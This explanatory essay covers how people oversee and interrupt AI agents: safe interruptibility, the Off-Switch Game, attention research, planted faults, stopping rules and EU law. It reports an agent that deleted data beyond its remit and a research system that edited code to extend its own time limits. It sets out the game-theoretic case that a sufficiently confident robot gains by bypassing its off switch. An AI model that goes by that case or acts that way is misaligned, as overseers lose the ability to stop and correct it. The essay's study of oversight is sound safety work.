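Suppose a robot goes outside and a person forces it to shut down because of rain. If the robot learns with the Sarsa algorithm, it updates its estimate of going outside using the value of shutting down, which lowers the estimate. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the robot explores enough. Sarsa is not, but it can be made safely interruptible by replacing the forced action in its update with one drawn from the robot's ordinary policy.

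The guarantee applies only in the long run. Constant interruptions could also keep the robot from exploring, so the proof for a robot that is still learning keeps θ below 1, and pressing the button sometimes does nothing. Other methods are harder to make safely interruptible. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible without modification. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that conditions sufficient for safe interruptibility when several agents learn jointly can be insufficient when each learns independently.

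Most of today's AI agents do not update their models while they work, so stopping one does not by itself teach it anything. An agent is more likely to learn to resist being stopped during training, if interrupted runs earn no reward. Neither the PocketOS case nor Yue's requires this explanation, because PocketOS had no chance to stop the agent and Yue's messages apparently never worked as a stop command.

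### When should an agent defer to a person?

An agent that plans ahead might resist being stopped, even if it never learned to, because it can't finish its task once someone switches it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the switch.

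Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to an overseer who stops 20% of good actions and 20% of bad ones | +8 | −16 | 0.8 |

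The robot gains a lot by deferring to a perfect overseer, who allows every good action and stops every bad one. The overseer in the last row stops good and bad actions equally often, so the robot learns nothing from this person's decisions about whether an action is good. It would do slightly better by ignoring them.

If the overseer stops a share *h* of bad actions and a share *f* of good ones, deferring is worth

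7 × (1 − *f*) − 6 × (1 − *h*) = 1 + 6*h* − 7*f*

This beats acting without asking if 6*h* is greater than 7*f*, which doesn't require a very good overseer. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. An overseer who stopped only that share of bad actions, and wrongly stopped 3% of good ones, would raise the average from 1 to about 1.6. Asking would then be worthwhile if it lowered that average by less than 0.6.

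Whether the robot should defer also depends on how unsure it is. Suppose an overseer stops 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. With the original odds, deferring to this person is worth 5.1. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring only 8.35. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is. With a fallible person, a sufficiently confident robot does better by bypassing the off switch. They think this is sometimes right. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

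But the robot's confidence may be misplaced. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the test copy. If it had used that guess to calculate the value of asking, it would have found little reason to ask. Designers can't simply make an agent doubt everything, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

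The game also consists of a single decision, whereas an agent on a long task may face hundreds. Each request takes the overseer time, and *h* may fall as requests pile up. The person in the game either knows how good the action is or, at worst, makes mistakes more often when little is at stake. A real overseer may see only a one-line command for each action and miss the most harmful actions. The robot in the game learns about the person's wishes only from whether the person uses the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

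It is also unclear how well the model describes AI agents built on language models, which may not choose actions by estimating their value to the user. Even if they did, under the model the agent would judge whether its overseer is competent enough to obey. That is a strong reason to build the stop control into the surrounding software, where it works whatever the agent concludes. Designers then have to decide who may use it. Orseau and Armstrong's framework lets people interrupt the agent only through means its designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message. A similar rule could keep the toddler from stopping the car.

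## What helps people step in at the right time?

Psychologists have tested several ways to keep people attentive enough to notice a fault and willing to abandon failing work. Most participants used simulators or ran imaginary companies, and few of these methods have been tested on people overseeing AI agents.

### Handing the task back for a few minutes

People who supervise a reliable machine might watch it more closely if they sometimes had to do its job. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation. For three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while supervising an automated engine monitor. In one group, everyone took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been catching too few of the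 automation's failures took over. The remaining participants had automation throughout.

All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took manual control for ten minutes caught significantly more afterward. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it didn't test whether the improvement would last a working day.

Shorter manual periods have been less successful. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), students had repeated five-minute periods of manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. They detected more malfunctions during the manual periods, but the benefit did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the 1996 result may be less dependable than it looks. The study split 54 students across six conditions,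 so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked during a similar 90-minute task. People looked at the automation less and less when it was perfectly reliable, and more and more when it never worked. Planned manual sessions made both trends much smaller. A designer would want the smaller decline, but the smaller increase is less welcome, because people whose automation always fails ought to be watching it more. Manual sessions may make people adapt less to the automation's record, whether it is good or bad.

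Sometimes the person needs more automation. In an experiment by Parasuraman (2009), people supervising several uncrewed vehicles got extra help from the automation when they began to miss changes on the display. They noticed more changes than people with a fixed amount of automation. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviewed research on systems that shift work between person and machine in this way. It found that these systems helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, though the evidence was limited.

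An overseer can't easily practice by taking over an agent's half-finished program for ten minutes, because understanding it may take longer than that. Doing one small, self-contained job by hand each day would be more practical. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI to preserve skill, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. The doctors in the disputed Polish colonoscopy study already alternated between the two, so alternating may not protect a skill.

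### Planting faults for people to find

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. This lets the airport measure a detection rate and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

It also makes threats seem more common, which should make screeners more willing to report them. The best strategy for the invented observer described earlier catches 44% of faults when one item in 1,000 is faulty, and 76% when one in 100 is. Planting enough faults to raise the apparent rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100 could produce the same gain in real faults caught, but false alarms would rise from about 3 to 27 per 1,000 harmless items.

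That is a bad exchange for this observer, who was already balancing the two kinds of error correctly. It is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more harm than about 75 false alarms, and here we assumed it does as much harm as 20. Missing a bomb on an aircraft clearly meets that threshold, but missing a layout error on a web page does not. Planted faults make more sense when people underestimate the danger or have stopped looking.

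The fakes also have to be convincing. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out that some planted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener might learn to spot the fakes without getting better at spotting bombs.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a signal that the overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Judging one person fairly would take many planted errors. Someone who catches 6 out of 10 could have a true detection rate of about 26% to 88% (95% confidence interval). Catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to 50% to 70%, but planting 100 errors at one per working day takes about five months. An organisation could get a useful estimate for a whole team much sooner.

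Planted errors must also be harmless if the overseer misses them. Anthropic's planted commands existed only on the screen, but in a real project someone would have to remove every missed error from the code.

Anthropic's experiment used planted faults only to measure attention. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest to testing whether such faults can improve it. Their participants fixed more silent defects after seeing which of their own solutions had failed, though practice may also have helped. Nobody seems to have checked whether the improvement lasts.

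### Breaks and reminders

According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, EU rules also limit airport screeners to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a shift. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study of planted images at real checkpoints. When the workload was high, the detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on. CASRA adds that breaks generally improve performance in attention tasks.

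A drop of 2% is small, and a break doesn't help an overseer who wasn't watching in the first place. Breaks are more likely to help people who review approval requests or finished code for hours. Unlike breaks, rotation and shifts, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, bring in a new overseer who doesn't know what the agent has done and may miss a fault while catching up.

Driver-monitoring systems are meant to restore attention instead, by warning drivers who look away or let go of the wheel. Some drivers on the Swedish test track obeyed such warnings and still failed to act. A program could similarly check whether an overseer has the agent's log open, but not whether the overseer is reading it sceptically or assuming that the agent knows best.

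A question might work better than a reminder, because the overseer has to think to answer it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. They also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A developer who had written "numbered pages at the bottom" could then compare that with the agent's plan for infinite scroll. However, people may start typing anything to dismiss the question, just as they click through approval prompts.

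### Making it easier to quit

Some people see that the work is failing and carry on anyway, and paying more attention won't help them. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies for this in an investment task like Staw's earlier one. People put less into a failing choice if they had set a minimum result beforehand, below which they would change course. It also helped to judge them on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome, and to make failure less threatening.

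Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied managers who had to decide whether to continue with a failing product launch. Committing to a stopping rule in advance reduced their persistence, and so did giving the decision to someone new.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger write-offs of bad loans. New managers may have been more willing to admit that the loans had failed. But they also had a selfish reason to write them off quickly, since the losses would look like their predecessor's fault. So the study is some evidence that newcomers give up on bad loans more readily, but weaker evidence that they do so at the right time.

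People who take over partway through can quit too readily. In poker experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues, players more often abandoned hands worth playing when a computer had made the first decision for them. A colleague who takes over the decision about an agent run may not share the original overseer's attachment to it, but may also know less about what it has achieved.

Judging overseers by their process is harder than judging them by results. A manager can easily see that a run failed or cost too much, but judging whether the overseer decided well requires finding out what they knew at the time. A manager who doesn't do this may conclude that an overseer who stopped an agent wasted the money, and that one who got lucky on the seventh attempt was persistent.

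### A stopping rule for an agent run

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's booking system to new software, and expects the job to take four hours and cost $80. Before starting, the developer could write down these rules:

- The agent pauses after six hours or $120, whichever comes first. It also pauses after three hours if the old bookings don't yet load in a test copy.
- A named colleague who did not start the run then decides whether to continue, start again or finish by hand. The developer supplies the facts but does not make the decision.
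- The colleague compares the remaining cost and the chance of success with the alternatives, and compares progress with the original plan.
- If the colleague does not answer, the agent stays paused.
- Any extension has its own limit and ends in another review.

The limit leads to a review instead of a cancellation because Heath's research suggests that people with a fixed budget sometimes quit just before the work produces results. Comparing progress with the original plan makes it harder to keep granting ten more minutes. The colleague can also ask for evidence, such as test results, instead of relying on the agent's report that it is almost done.

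The agent must not be able to change the limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test that the company Sakana AI ran on a system for automating research. When the system's experiments ran over their time limits, it tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster.

A colleague's review may take more time than it saves on short jobs. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs that reach their limit, half should stop, but the developer would continue them all. A colleague spends 15 minutes on each run, stops 30 of the 50 bad ones, and wrongly stops 5 of the 50 good ones. If each bad run would have wasted another four hours and each wrong stop loses eight hours, the reviews save 120 hours, but wrong stops lose 40 and reviewing takes 25, for a net gain of 55 hours. If each bad run would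 have wasted only 30 minutes and each wrong stop loses one hour, the reviews save 15 hours, but wrong stops lose 5 and reviewing still takes 25, for a net loss of 15 hours.

The parts of this rule come from experiments on people making investment and business decisions. Nobody seems to have tested them together on an agent run.

### What organisations could do

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to measure the quality of oversight. Reviewers may have stopped checking if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if they don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. But the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have become faster, so organisations need to compare these signs with whether reviewers catch planted errors, or with a later audit.

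Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the organisation measures. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the window open while doing something else.

They also argue that careless approvals can do lasting harm if developers use them to train agents. An agent might then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even more careless. This is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

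Another proposal is that the person checking the work should not benefit from its approval. This would remove one reason to overlook problems, but most people who use an agent both want the result and oversee the work. Separating the roles means paying for a second person who knows the subject.

Passi and Singh base their recommendations on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. By luck, its answer was close enough to pass the check, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

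The lead researcher also used a quick visual check on a different task. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong. Overseers in other fields could choose a similar sign before a run starts, though it won't catch everything. In the fly task, an agent could shift every label by one video frame and the graph would still look plausible.

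Passi and Singh conclude that organisations should decide in advance who may halt an agent, cancel its access, demand a rerun or challenge its output. These people need time for this work, and it should count as part of their job. Passi and Singh also advise organisations to secure access to the relevant logs before they adopt an agent, so that an investigation does not depend on the vendor's goodwill.

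These proposals are sensible, but neither publication tests them. Researchers have tested a few of the more technical ideas with AI agents. For example, Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval, and in Yan's experiment, letting software approve the harmless requests did not make people better at refusing the rest. There seem to be no trials of rotation, separate roles or protected time with people overseeing agents.

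### What the rules require

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as education and the administration of justice. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that they are not necessarily high-risk. A coding agent that builds a booking page probably isn't.

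The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

Under Article 14, a company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can always do this with agents, because they may not understand what an agent is doing in time, and some actions have no safe state to return to.

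The Act also requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But awareness is one of the weaker remedies, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. A supplier could satisfy the Act's wording with a warning that doesn't change how overseers behave.

Lawyers seem to disagree about how much the Act requires of the organisation using the system. The organisation must appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly oblige it to carry out the oversight measures that the supplier specifies, but a legal scholar in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues says it must carry them out as the supplier instructs. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a supplier could build a good review procedure that its customers don't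 have to use.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out research priorities and has no legal force. Its companion report on agents says that people can't approve every action in a long task, so they should make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The report cites a Singapore government framework that lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user.

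The companion report also says organisations can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This saves attention for the cases that need it, but it could turn one person's complacency into official policy. An agent's record looks better than it should if nobody has noticed its silent failures. Before relaxing the rules, an organisation should have someone thoroughly check a random sample of the agent's work, including runs that seemed to go well. It should also judge the agent's reliability only on tasks similar to the ones it plans to stop reviewing.

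### Does naming an overseer just assign blame?

Someone has to be responsible for answering an agent's questions and responding to alarms. If these go to a whole team, each member may assume that someone else will respond. Naming one overseer solves that problem, but it doesn't by itself enable that person to prevent harm.

Passi and Singh use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the overseer similarly absorbs the blame to protect the companies that designed and deployed the system. Calling the user at PocketOS the overseer, for example, would not have given that person a way to stop the deletion.

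Langer and colleagues argue that two of the conditions for effective oversight, control over the system and access to the relevant knowledge, are also conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks them cannot do the job well and does not deserve the blame when it goes wrong.

Some people who miss a fault are still responsible for missing it. A developer who approves a readable plan without reading it, despite having the time and authority to stop the agent, has control and chooses not to use it. The developer may also have chosen the agent, given it too much access and neglected to keep backups. They remain responsible for those decisions even if they could not have stopped the final command.

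Planted faults could help separate these cases. If nearly every trained person in the same position catches a certain kind of error, it is reasonable to ask why one overseer missed it. But if most people fail in the same way, as Anthropic's testers did, disciplining the person whose mistake became public will do little to protect the next user. The organisation should change the task or stop counting the overseer's approval as a safeguard.
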